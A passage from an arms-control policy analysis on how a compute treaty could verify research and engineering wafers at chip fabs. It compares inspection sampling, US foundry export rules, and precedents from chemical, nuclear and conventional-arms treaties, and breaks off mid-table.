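Here the experiment is genuine but the quantity is too large. If a test needs 230 H100s and the fab makes 1,000, the other 770 are almost fifty times what the November 2025 draft agreement allows in an undeclared group. Even a surplus of 17 would exceed that limit. No fab can plan its output so precisely, so an inspector has to follow the surplus chips as well as ask why they exist:

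> samples made = on test + used up in testing + in storage + sent to others + destroyed

Suppose a development lot and the lots that follow it yield 1,000 working chips. If 230 are on test, 300 are with named customers and 50 are in a locked cabinet, the other 420 are unaccounted for.

A surplus often has an honest cause. Early yields are hard to predict, so a team that needs 230 chips has to plan for a poor yield. On the pessimistic assumptions for a new process, a lot gives about 27 good H100-size dies, so the team might start nine lots. If the design turned out to tolerate defects well, each lot could give about 200, and the team would have 1,800 chips instead of 243. Programmers also need samples to write software before the launch, and server makers need them to test boards and cooling. A large customer may want to link several dozen in one rack to test the network, as someone would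 to train a model.

Memory and packaging orders help separate these cases. At five stacks of memory per H100, 230 packaged samples need 1,150 stacks, plus some allowance for losses. An order for 3,500 stacks would be enough for 700 accelerators, and the company should be able to say who is getting them. People who receive samples for testing also tend to report bugs, return chips and ask for replacements, so a few hundred chips that went to one address and led to no correspondence would look odd.

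### Finished wafers reported as scrap

A working fab scraps wafers throughout the process and for many reasons, such as a dropped wafer, an overheated machine or contamination found at inspection. Each event has a time, a machine and a reason, and usually leaves some silicon behind. A fab has much less reason to discard a wafer that has completed every step and passed its electrical tests. An inspector should therefore look for scrap that clusters at the end of the process, wafers recorded as scrap despite good test results, and scrapped wafers that left no remains.

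A fab can have legitimate reasons to scrap wafers late in production. A mistake in an early step may not show up until the final electrical test, and the fab then discards the whole lot. On a new process, a finished wafer may have almost no working dies. Engineers cut up some of the best wafers to see what a good transistor looks like. A company may also destroy working prototypes to keep a design secret.

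*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, by Mauricio Baker, discusses a similar lie about finished chips, in which somebody reports melting them but keeps them. Baker suggests that inspectors watch the destruction, with unattended cameras as a backup. He also proposes storing unwanted chips until they are obsolete, instead of destroying them. Wafers would be easy to store, because 25 fit in one carrier. But storage could last many years under a compute treaty, because an old chip becomes more useful to a violator as training methods improve.

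Fabs could make scrap entries much easier to verify by keeping scrapped wafers whole until the next visit. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, so a scrapped 25-wafer lot should leave about 3.2 kg of silicon. An inspector who weighs a bag of fragments can confirm that amount but learns little about which wafers it came from. A whole wafer still has its identification number and pattern, and an inspector could check both in a few minutes.

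### A pilot line used for supply

A false entry can cover a whole line, when the owner declares it as a development line and then quietly turns it into a small factory. Ordinary development tends to be irregular, as it is at CEA-Leti, so it would be surprising if one large-die product took up a growing share of the wafers, with a fixed route, few holds and a shipment to a packaging company every two weeks.

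A small accelerator run would be less surprising on a pilot line that was about to become a factory anyway. A successful pilot line settles on a process, runs the same product repeatedly to measure its yield, and sends out more and more working chips. Its owner may openly sell some of them, as Rapidus might. The work on the floor looks the same whether the owner is preparing for production or already supplying somebody in secret, so an inspector has to find out where the chips go.

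Comparing the company's reported yield with its packaging orders can help reveal a hidden run. If it reports about one good die per wafer, 100 wafers a month should give it roughly 100 chips. If it regularly orders packaging for 1,000 chips a month, either the yield is much better than reported or the dies are coming from elsewhere. This comparison may be more reliable than the lot records, since research fabs often don't track wafers that leave their lots for a test.

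### Which detection methods still work?

Baker suggests three ways to detect a fab that underreports its production. Instruments on the machines or their power supplies would measure output. Monitors would look for undeclared purchases of manufacturing materials and, through permanent checks at the gates, for undeclared shipments of chips. He would add worker interviews and tips, along with inspections at random times and on short notice.

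All of these can expose wafers that the fab left out of its declaration. Some are much weaker when the wafers are in the declaration under a false description:

| Method | If the fab didn't declare the wafers | If it declared them under a false label |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments on machines | The count is too high | The count agrees, so the instruments must also record masks and steps |
| Purchase monitoring | Blank wafers and chemicals exceed the declared work | The "experiment" explains those, but perhaps not the masks, memory or packaging |
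| Gate checks | Undeclared chips leave the site | Still useful if guards can recognise an AI die and check its destination |
| Interviews and tips | Staff may know of extra production | Staff may know that no experiment took place |
| Random inspections | Inspectors find wafers that are not in the records | Inspectors have to recognise what is on the wafer |

Hiding a run this way weakens machine instruments more than any other check. Baker thinks that a combination of instruments, searches for undeclared machines, checks for diverted chips and a waiting period before destruction could have at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting each attempted violation. But his system is meant to detect very large numbers of secret chips, and its instruments measure production levels, so they would count a mislabelled wafer correctly without revealing the false label. To detect the mislabelling, a lithography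 machine's instrument would have to record which mask the machine used on each wafer, and a chipmaker would object to that much more strongly than to a simple count.

Monitoring purchases is more useful if it extends beyond the fab. A fab uses the same silicon and chemicals whether an experiment is real or a cover for making accelerators, but a violator who wants working accelerators also needs memory and advanced packaging. A company that already buys both in bulk could still hide a small order among its ordinary purchases.

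A covert run may be harder to hide from people than from instruments. At D2, several groups had to handle each experiment before it started. An inspector could ask an engineer about the purpose and results of their last four lots. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and think these could help check many kinds of claims, including those about chip production. A government that ran the covert project itself could choose loyal staff and keep the group small, but it would still need people who can package and test the chips.

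### How many lots would inspectors have to check?

Inspectors can't examine everything, so they would probably choose lots at random. Suppose M of the N lots in a fab are false. A random check misses the false lots with probability 1 − M/N, and n independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − M/N)^n. Setting this equal to 1 − p, where p is the desired chance of finding at least one, gives

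> n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Baker uses a version of this formula for chips in data centres. He supposes that 2.5 billion chips are available and that a serious violation would take between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. Inspectors would then need 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the chips used in the violation. That is a lot of work, but it covers at most about 0.02 per cent of the chips.

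A fab has far fewer lots, and a violator may need only one. The model fab starts 240 engineering lots a month. If 15 are false, M/N is 6.25 per cent and the formula gives 35.7, so inspectors would need 36 checks for a 90 per cent chance. The formula assumes that they might pick the same lot twice. Real inspectors would not repeat a check, which makes little difference with 15 false lots and a large one with a single false lot:

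| False lots among 240 | H100s they could hold | Checks by the formula | Checks if inspectors never repeat a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10,500 | 36 | 34 |
| 5 | 3,500 | 110 | 88 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 276 | 164 |
| 1 | 700 | 552 | 216 |

For a single false lot, the formula gives more checks than there are lots. If inspectors never check the same lot twice, they need to check 90 per cent of the 240 lots, or 216. Random sampling would therefore work well against somebody who wanted 10,000 accelerators in a month, but badly against somebody who wanted only 700, which is enough for a forbidden training run.

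Inspectors are more likely to catch a violator who starts false lots repeatedly. If they check 36 lots every month and the violator starts one false lot every month, each false lot has a 15 per cent chance of discovery. The chance that inspectors have found at least one passes 50 per cent in the fifth month and 90 per cent in the fifteenth, but by the fifth month the violator could have 3,500 H100s.

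These figures assume that a check always recognises a false lot, which is optimistic because a qualification lot and a covert lot can consist of identical wafers. If inspectors recognised a false lot only half the time, detecting at least one of 15 false lots would take about 73 checks by the same formula. If there were only one false lot, checking all 240 lots would give them only an even chance of detecting it.

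Targeting the checks could help inspectors more than adding staff. A lot with one printed layer can't contain accelerators, so inspectors could use the lithography records to set aside most partial-flow lots. If a third of the 240 lots are on a full route, 80 remain, and checking 72 of them would give a 90 per cent chance of finding a single false one. If only ten of those 80 use masks for large AI dies, inspectors could check all ten. They would still have to confirm that the records are genuine and occasionally sample the excluded lots, because a violator who knew those lots were never checked could hide accelerators among them. Small chiplets would make it harder to decide which masks are suspicious.

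Some of those ten lots would almost certainly be declared honestly. If nine were qualification work and one was falsely declared, a rule that treated repeated identical lots as proof of cheating would be wrong about nine of the ten. The inspectors would have to follow the chips from all ten lots to their test chambers, customers or storage cabinets.

### The TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators

The nearest real case involved ordinary production, and no one has reported that it was falsely labelled as research. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a die made by TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. American rules had stopped TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a die it had made for Sophgo was found to match the one in the accelerator. Sophgo denied any business relationship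 with Huawei. In January 2025 the United States put Sophgo on its Entity List.

In March 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited government officials who put the number of dies at more than two million. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated nearly three million, and the chairman of the House Select Committee on China has written of "millions". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, concluded in May 2025 that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of those controls, according to the Congressional Research Service.

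Huawei's two million dies were far too many to pass as research, even with an engineering label on the wafers. If the dies were the size of an H100, making that many good ones would take about 71,000 wafers, or 2,860 lots, which is a full year of the model fab's engineering lots. Huawei's die is smaller, so the actual wafer count would be somewhat lower.

No public evidence suggests that TSMC miscounted its wafers. The deception was about who would use the dies, so a wafer account could have balanced throughout. A laboratory discovered it by taking apart a finished accelerator, after the dies had already been made. A smaller covert run might never be exposed this way, because a government that kept 700 accelerators for its own use would have no reason to sell one.

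### The American rule for foundries

BIS responded with the foundry due-diligence rule, which took effect on 16 January 2025. Until then, foundries relied heavily on what customers said about their chips, and the main warning sign was a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this was not enough. Some chips with fewer transistors still exceeded the performance limits. A customer could also order dies just under the warning level and have another company package them into something more powerful. Contracts might forbid the foundry to study the design file, and even with the file, the foundry could struggle to work out a chip's performance.

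BIS therefore turned to facts that are easier to check. A foundry always knows which process it used, and it can learn the transistor count from the company that packages the chip. Under the rule, BIS presumes that any logic chip made on a 16 or 14 nm process or a newer one is a controlled AI chip, and the exporter needs a licence unless it can rebut the presumption. It can do so in three ways:

- A designer that BIS has approved, or that meets the conditions for an authorised designer, vouches for the chip.
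- The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that the transistor count is below the limit.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list does the same.

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors. It can rise to about 40 billion, depending on the year and on whether the chip contains high-bandwidth memory, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. At the density of an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, 30 billion would take up roughly 305 mm² of silicon. A 10 mm by 10 mm chiplet would have about 10 billion, well below the limit. But the count applies to the packaged chip, so four of those chiplets in one package would exceed the basic limit.

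These tests would help detect a mislabelled research lot, because the process and transistor count don't depend on what the fab calls the wafers. The rule also requires foundries to vet new customers and report on them to BIS, which might have exposed an intermediary like the one in the Huawei case.

The due-diligence rule's status was unclear for some time after May 2025, when BIS said it would not enforce a companion rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China complained that the announcement left it uncertain whether foundries could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the new checks, and he urged BIS to confirm that they could not. By mid-2026 the law firm Miller & Chevalier was describing the due-diligence rule as still in effect. In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer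 Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026. Applicants can then count as authorised for another 180 days while BIS considers their applications.

A stricter version took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally repeals most of the companion rule but keeps the presumption about advanced chips and narrows the ways to rebut it. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a Korean newspaper report, says foundries and approved packaging companies can no longer vouch for chips whose designer is based or has its ultimate parent in China, Russia or certain other countries. The same now applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Only the route through an approved or authorised designer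 remains. The report says the change is meant to stop Chinese-funded shell companies from splitting a design into chips that each stay below the transistor limit.

The change quickly affected ordinary products. 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, citing the *Financial Times* and Reuters, reports that Samsung and TSMC told Chinese customers they would hold back some advanced chips until American licences arrived. Phone chips were also affected, and an industry source expected the United States to license them but thought the delay could seriously disrupt production. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, reports that chips for televisions and cars were also at risk. A presumption based on the process is hard to evade, but it also covers a great many chips unrelated to AI.

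It is also an export control. It can stop a foundry from sending dies to a foreign customer under a false description, and it gives an honest foundry a reason to ask questions. It would do little about a fab that made accelerators for its own government and never exported them.

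## How have other treaties treated research quantities?

A compute treaty, unlike an export control, would have to govern what a country makes for itself. Older treaties do this for weapons materials and machines that scientists have good reasons to study. Some exempt small quantities, some limit the research itself, and some exempt whatever serves an approved purpose. An exemption is safe only if it is small compared with the quantity that would do harm, and this is harder to achieve for wafers than for the items those treaties cover.

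### Chemical weapons: from 100 grams to a tonne

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets countries keep small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals, which it lists in Schedule 1. These include sarin, mustard gas and saxitoxin, a shellfish poison. Armies need real nerve agent to test gas masks and detectors, and medical researchers study some of the toxins.

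The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, in amounts that the country can justify. A country may hold no more than 1 tonne in total at any time and may acquire no more than 1 tonne in a year. Within that ceiling, the rules depend on where the work happens and how much each site makes:

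| Site | Most it may make in a year | Purposes | Declarations and inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility | The national total of 1 tonne | All four | Yes |
| One other facility for protective work | 10 kg | Protective | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | 10 kg each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Yes, above 100 g |
| Laboratories | Less than 100 g each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | None |

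The small-scale facility also has to be physically small. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, vessels over 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines may not run continuously. An inspector can measure a vessel without judging anyone's intentions. But 500 litres of a liquid as dense as water weigh half a tonne, so a few large batches could still exceed the ceiling on quantity. Inspectors therefore also check the declared quantities, partly with instruments that stay on site.

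The government declares a new facility, with a description and a list of its equipment, at least 180 days before work begins. Each year it forecasts what the facility will make, and afterwards it reports how much the facility made, used, shipped and stored, with the purpose of each use and the recipient of each shipment. An inspector could answer most questions about an engineering lot from a wafer account with the same entries. Shipments to another country normally need 30 days' notice, although a sender can report a medical sample of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin at the time of transfer.

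At the 10 kg facilities, inspectors also check that the quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose" and that nobody has diverted any of the material. Inspectors under a chip treaty would have to make the same judgement about quantity at a fab with 1,000 engineering samples and a test that needs 230.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, laboratories that make less than 100 g a year do not have to declare anything. Their output still counts towards the one-tonne national limit, but only their own government can add it up. More than 10,000 such laboratories would have to work for a year to make a tonne. A drop of some nerve agents can kill, so 100 g is dangerous, but it is very little for fighting a war. The Convention's definition of a chemical weapons production facility also excludes plants that could make less than a tonne.

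These limits are much less useful against an assassin. In 2018 somebody poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The treaty's parties did not add Novichoks to Schedule 1 until 2019, so its declaration rules did not apply to them at the time of the attack. Using them as weapons was already illegal.

### Small quantities under nuclear safeguards

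Nuclear inspections first applied to research. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, approved its first inspection system in January 1961. The system, set out in *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, the material they used and produced, and small research facilities. It applied to materials and equipment that the agency had supplied or that countries had placed under its inspection.

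Even this system had exemptions. A country with no more than 200 g of plutonium or fully enriched uranium was not inspected. A country with up to 1 kg had to send the agency one routine report a year but had no routine inspections. Reactors below 3 megawatts were also exempt, but a country's exempt reactors could total no more than 6 megawatts, so it could not avoid inspection by building many small ones. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, inspections later expanded to cover all of a country's nuclear facilities.

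That wider system follows a model agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), for countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. They accept safeguards, meaning accounts and inspections, on all nuclear material in peaceful use. On request, the agency exempts up to 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium in total, 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and 20 tonnes each of thorium and the most depleted uranium. Enriched uranium counts towards the kilogram by a formula, where enrichment is the fraction of the uranium that is the isotope U-235:

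> at 20 per cent enrichment or more: counted weight = weight × enrichment
>
> below 20 per cent: counted weight = weight × 5 × enrichment²

A country that exempted only uranium could therefore exempt about 1.1 kg at 90 per cent enrichment, 5 kg at 20 per cent or 80 kg at 5 per cent. The formula allows more of a material that would need more work before it could be used in a bomb.

The kilogram limit applies to the whole country at any one time, so opening another laboratory doesn't raise it. If a country wants to process or store exempt material together with safeguarded material, the agreement has to provide for reapplying safeguards to the exempt material. Otherwise the country could use an exempt stock to explain away a discrepancy in the main account.

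Dawn's *South Korea made near bomb grade uranium* puts the core of one weapon at 7 to 10 kg of plutonium or 15 to 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium. The exemption covers 10 to 14 per cent of the plutonium for a bomb, or 4 to 7 per cent of the uranium. This is a much larger share than chemical laboratories are allowed, which may be why a country has to request the exemption.

The 1972 system concentrated on declared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports that the system repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments responded by strengthening the system with the Additional Protocol, which a country can add to its existing agreement (IAEA, *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, 1997).

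Under the protocol, a country has to report how much exempted material it has, where it is and what it is for, though the material can stay out of the detailed accounts. The country also has to describe research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, such as spinning an empty centrifuge. This duty covers work that the government funds, authorises or controls. For private research, it covers only enrichment, reprocessing and the processing of certain wastes, and the government need only make "every reasonable effort" to find out. The duty does not cover theoretical or basic science.

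Inspectors can visit exempted material, count it and take samples, usually with 24 hours' notice. They can visit research that involves no nuclear material only to resolve a question or an inconsistency, and a government that can't provide access may offer other evidence. Under the protocol, the agency may not verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors will therefore never visit most declared research, but if they find something odd, they have a declaration to compare it with.

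### What South Korea's laboratories concealed

South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004. That August, the government told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), they had started with 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal and produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. Enrichment averaged about 10 per cent and reached as high as 77 per cent.

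The institute was already using the same laser technique on other elements, including gadolinium, so the uranium experiments fitted easily into a legitimate programme. About 14 scientists took part, and South Korea said that only the institute's president had authorised the experiments. Related experiments in the 1990s used depleted uranium that was exempt from safeguards, but the IAEA found that South Korea should still have reported this use.

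In an older experiment, in 1981, scientists in Seoul irradiated a small fuel assembly containing 2.5 kg of depleted uranium in a research reactor for 82 days. South Korea had reported the assembly to the IAEA. In April and May 1982 the scientists dissolved it to study how to separate the plutonium that had formed inside. But an inventory dated 31 May listed the assembly as still in the reactor, and in 1983 South Korea reported it as discarded without having been irradiated. South Korea's accounts included the assembly but described it falsely, much as a fab might report a production wafer as an experiment.

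The IAEA first found evidence of that experiment in November 1997, when it detected two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium in samples from the reactor's hot cells, the shielded chambers for handling radioactive material. The agency was still new to sampling hot cells and treated the result cautiously. It raised the matter with South Korea in December 1999, but South Korea did not admit to the experiment. More samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea acknowledged the experiment in March 2004, 22 years after it took place. South Korean officials said no operating records remained by then. The 1972 model agreement requires countries to keep records for only five years.

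The laser work came to light differently. The IAEA asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. It admitted inspectors under the new protocol in March 2004 but did not let them take samples, and still maintained that the programme had used no nuclear material. It changed its account in August, when it submitted its first declaration under the protocol. A third experiment, an attempt at chemical enrichment between 1979 and 1981, emerged after the agency asked about information it had found in open sources. No imbalance in the material accounts led to the discovery of any of the three experiments.

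The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* suggests that the research institute thought it could conceal the laser experiments because they had enriched so little uranium. The 200 milligrams were at most 1/75,000 of the uranium needed for a weapon, even ignoring the low average enrichment. The fuel assembly held about 0.7 g of plutonium, or 1/10,000 of the lower estimate for a plutonium weapon. The IAEA said the quantities were not significant, but called the nature of the work and the failure to report it a matter of serious concern. The scientists had gained practical experience of enrichment and plutonium separation.

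Inspectors in a fab couldn't rely on finding the equivalent of those two particles. Plutonium in a hot cell is suspicious if nobody has declared any there, but a covert lot of accelerators would leave the same residues on the machines as any other lot made by that process. Inspectors would have to get their evidence from the records, the staff and the chips themselves.

### Iran's limits on research centrifuges

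The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited research directly. Iran accepted restrictions on uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. For ten years it could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest model, the IR-1. Newer models enrich faster, so a programme of research on them could have prepared Iran to expand production quickly, or could itself have become a small production plant.

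The text issued by the UN Security Council (2016) has separate limits for each newer centrifuge model. A cascade is a group of centrifuges connected so that uranium becomes more enriched as it passes from one to the next.

| Model | Research allowed in the first ten years |
|---|---|
| IR-4 | One machine and one cascade of up to 10, with uranium |
| IR-5 | One machine, with uranium |
| IR-6 and IR-8 | Single machines and "intermediate cascades" with uranium, then up to 30 machines of each from eight and a half years |
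| IR-2m, IR-6s and IR-7 | Mechanical tests only, on up to two machines of each |

Iran also had to take apart two research cascades of 164 centrifuges each and put the machines in monitored storage. It could study new centrifuge models on a computer, but needed approval from a commission of the deal's parties before testing a prototype. For 15 years, it had to conduct every test with uranium at one pilot plant in Natanz.

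One rule barred Iran from accumulating enriched uranium through research. For the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades, Iran had to weld the pipes so that the enriched and depleted streams flowed back together and neither could be drawn off. Engineers could still measure how well the centrifuges worked. The equivalent for a full-flow lot would be to test the dies and then destroy them under observation.

The deal also covered breakages and spare parts. The IAEA had to confirm that a centrifuge had failed before Iran removed it. There is no such check for scrapped wafers. For 20 years, inspectors would count and number the centrifuges' rotor tubes and monitor the equipment that made them. Once a year, the agency would also confirm that the scale of the research matched a plan Iran had submitted in advance.

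VOA reported that the Iran nuclear deal was unclear about how many IR-6 centrifuges Iran could test before it was allowed 30 after eight and a half years. The published text says "intermediate cascades" without giving a number. VOA also reported, citing an IAEA report, that Iran had installed up to 33 IR-6 centrifuges by mid-2019 and tested 10.

Iran kept to the nuclear deal's research limits for more than three years. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces Third Nuclear Breach* cites a May 2019 IAEA report that Iran's research had accumulated no enriched uranium. The United States had left the deal the year before. On 5 September 2019, President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would drop all its research commitments, according to the IAEA (2019). On 25 September, the IAEA found that the cascades already installed on two research lines were accumulating enriched uranium or ready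 to do so. Iran was also reinstalling pipes for two cascades of 164 centrifuges.

Iran had taken 20 days to start turning research equipment into production equipment. Inspectors saw this because they still had access to the plant, but they have since lost access to the main sites. In November 2026, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that Iran had not let the agency return to any of the nuclear facilities that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Inspectors had also still not seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared that year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes the agency as calling renewed access "critical". A declaration is of little use if inspectors can't visit the site.

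### Exemptions for a purpose or a status

Two other treaties exempt research without setting a fixed quantity. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but its parties have agreed to exempt laboratory and analytical uses, such as using a banned solvent as a reference standard. Suppliers have to sell the chemicals at high purity in small, marked containers, which makes them expensive for a factory to use for cleaning metal parts. Governments report the amounts each year, and the parties have withdrawn the exemption for some uses after other methods became available.

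An open-ended exemption is tolerable here because the damage depends on total worldwide emissions. A laboratory that cheats adds a little to the harm, but no single bottle is enough to push emissions past a dangerous threshold.

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited the tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons that countries could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Article III excludes from the count any that a country uses exclusively for research and development, along with those still in manufacture, in historical collections, or awaiting disposal or export. A few prototype tanks matter little when each side has thousands of ordinary ones.

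However, states can exploit exemptions based on status by relabelling their weapons. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union argued that the weapons of three army divisions no longer counted because it had moved the divisions to its navy's coastal defence forces. The other parties objected, and the dispute delayed ratification until the Soviet Union agreed in June 1991 to make offsetting cuts. The dispute did not involve the research exemption, but a fab could label production lots as engineering lots in much the same way. Russia withdrew from the treaty in 2023.

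### Exempt and harmful quantities

The numerical exemptions can be compared with harmful quantities. For chips, the nearest equivalent to a harmful quantity is the limit of 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would set outside monitored facilities. For chemicals, it is the national ceiling of 1 tonne.

| Exemption or case | Amount | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical laboratory with no declaration | Under 100 g a year | 1 tonne | Under 1/10,000 |
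| Approved chemical research facility | 10 kg a year | 1 tonne | 1/100 |
| Plutonium exempt from safeguards | 1 kg per country | 7 to 10 kg | 1/10 to 1/7 |
| South Korea's plutonium | 0.7 g | 7 to 10 kg | 1/14,000 to 1/10,000 |
| One wafer of H100s | 28 good dies | 16 H100s | 1.75 |
| One lot of H100s | 700 good dies | 16 H100s | 44 |

Seven kilograms of plutonium can make a bomb, but 16 H100s would need two years to reach the draft agreement's limit for a training run, so the benchmarks are not equivalent. If the harmful quantity were 1,000 H100s, one wafer would be about 3 per cent of it, a smaller share than the plutonium exemption allows, but a full lot would still be 70 per cent. Whether a single wafer is too much therefore depends on how dangerous a small cluster is, while a full lot is too much on either measure.

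Exempting experimental wafers one by one would be riskier than the plutonium exemption because the exemption could be used repeatedly. The plutonium exemption is limited to one kilogram in total per country, however many laboratories the country has. If a treaty exempted each experimental wafer separately, 36 wafers would be enough for 1,000 H100s, and the model fab starts 6,000 engineering wafers a month.

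Part of the difficulty is that a chemist can choose the size of an experiment, and can make a milligram of nerve agent if a gram is more than the test needs. A fab testing its normal 300 mm process has to use a whole wafer. It could print accelerators on only a few parts of the wafer and leave the rest blank, but etching and polishing behave differently when less of the surface carries a pattern, so the result would be a poorer guide to production. Small test structures would avoid this problem, but engineers eventually have to test the full chip.

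A research sample of plutonium is also far from being a weapon. Somebody would have to collect thousands of samples like South Korea's and then build the bomb. A good H100 die from an engineering lot, however, is the same as one from a production lot, and both still need memory and packaging.

Chips also last, whereas a laboratory uses up much of its nerve agent in tests and a bomb explodes only once. An accelerator can work on one training run for months and then start another, so a small number of chips can make up for their lack of speed by running longer.

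The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes slowly enough that the one-kilogram limit in the 1972 model is still usable. But if AI training kept getting three times more efficient each year, a wafer that held 3 per cent of a harmful quantity would hold about seven times the harmful quantity after five years.

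## Should a compute treaty exempt, cap or declare research wafers?

The right rule depends mainly on how many accelerators could go uncounted without undermining the treaty. If the limit is 100,000 chips, a tight cap on research wafers could be enough. If it is 16, as in the November 2025 draft agreement, no cap is low enough, because a single wafer exceeds the limit, and inspectors would have to track every large working die. A treaty with a low limit would therefore need strict rules for the few research wafers that could become accelerators and light rules for the rest.

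No published proposal seems to have a rule specifically for research wafers. The closest arguments appear in writing on production quotas, export caps and chip tracking.

### Three simple rules in one fab

The case for exemption is that most engineering wafers never become chips, that the experiments improve everything else the fab makes, and that exempting them would keep inspectors away from the fab's most valuable secrets. No one in the treaty debate is known to have made this argument, though Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) come fairly close in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They would oversee only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, to avoid intruding on smaller activities. Their six layers of verification, none of which depends on counting wafers, are security features in the chips, network taps, sensors in data centres, whistleblowers, interviews and national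 intelligence.

Full exemption would leave up to 6,000 of the model fab's 40,000 monthly wafer starts outside the account. Those wafers could hold up to 168,000 good H100 dies, or about 55,000 if only a third were full-flow. Both figures are far above the thousands of chips that concern Baker and colleagues, so their scheme would have to rely on its other layers to find the accelerators later. The number of exempt wafers might also grow, because a fab chooses its own labels and would benefit from labelling more wafers "engineering".

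A cap on research wafers is attractive because inspectors would only have to count them, and a fab could run any experiment within its cap without showing anyone the design. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes production quotas for high-performance chips in general, modelled partly on the American quotas for controlled drugs, which depend on projected legitimate use. A regulator could set a research quota the same way and adjust it as needs change.

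A cap of 1 per cent of starts would be 400 research wafers a month at the model fab. It makes more sense as an allowance, with 400 research wafers left out of the account and the rest recorded like product. A strict limit on experiments would stop 5,600 of the fab's 6,000 engineering starts, which no chipmaker is likely to accept. But the wafers left out under an allowance could hold 11,200 H100s a month, or 134,400 a year.

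Even for a limit of 100,000 chips, the cap would therefore have to be cumulative. A fab using the 1 per cent allowance would pass 100,000 in nine months. With an allowance of 0.1 per cent it would take more than seven years, but ten such fabs together would take only nine months. A treaty would have to divide one total among all the fabs, much as the nuclear exemption allows one kilogram of plutonium per country rather than per laboratory.

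A cap in wafers also goes out of date as chips improve. Four hundred wafers of Nvidia's 2026 Rubin would carry about 48,000 H100-equivalents, so the 1 per cent allowance would pass 100,000 H100-equivalents in just over two months. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members make up more than 99 per cent of the American industry by revenue, raised this problem about an American export rule that the government has since largely repealed. It said that some members' products had nearly quadrupled in processing performance in two years. It also warned that caps encourage companies to apply early and for more than they need. A fab with a monthly allowance might likewise run experiments it doesn't need in order to use the allowance up.

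Counting in H100-equivalents would keep the cap up to date, but someone would then have to examine the designs, and the cap's main attraction is that nobody has to. The fab can't always do this itself. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that foundries could not calculate the performance of some customers' chips, because another American rule stopped them from relying on specifications from designers the government had not approved.

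Declaration requires an entry for every lot, with no allowance for uncounted wafers, so a fab that wants to hide accelerators has to falsify the record. Scher makes a similar argument for registering research plans in advance. Any later violation would mean that either the authorities misclassified the work or someone evaded registration, and evasion is hard to excuse as an accident. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that chipmakers log every wafer batch in a tamper-proof ledger, which inspectors would compare with factory output and shipments. Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to work in principle at any threshold, because it follows each chip from the fab onwards.

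But declarations are only reliable if inspectors can catch false ones. Random checks would usually miss a single false lot, so inspectors would have to identify the few lots that could hold accelerators and examine all of them.

| Rule | Research wafers outside the account each month | H100s they could hold | What the rule depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Up to 6,000 | Up to 168,000 | Honest labels |
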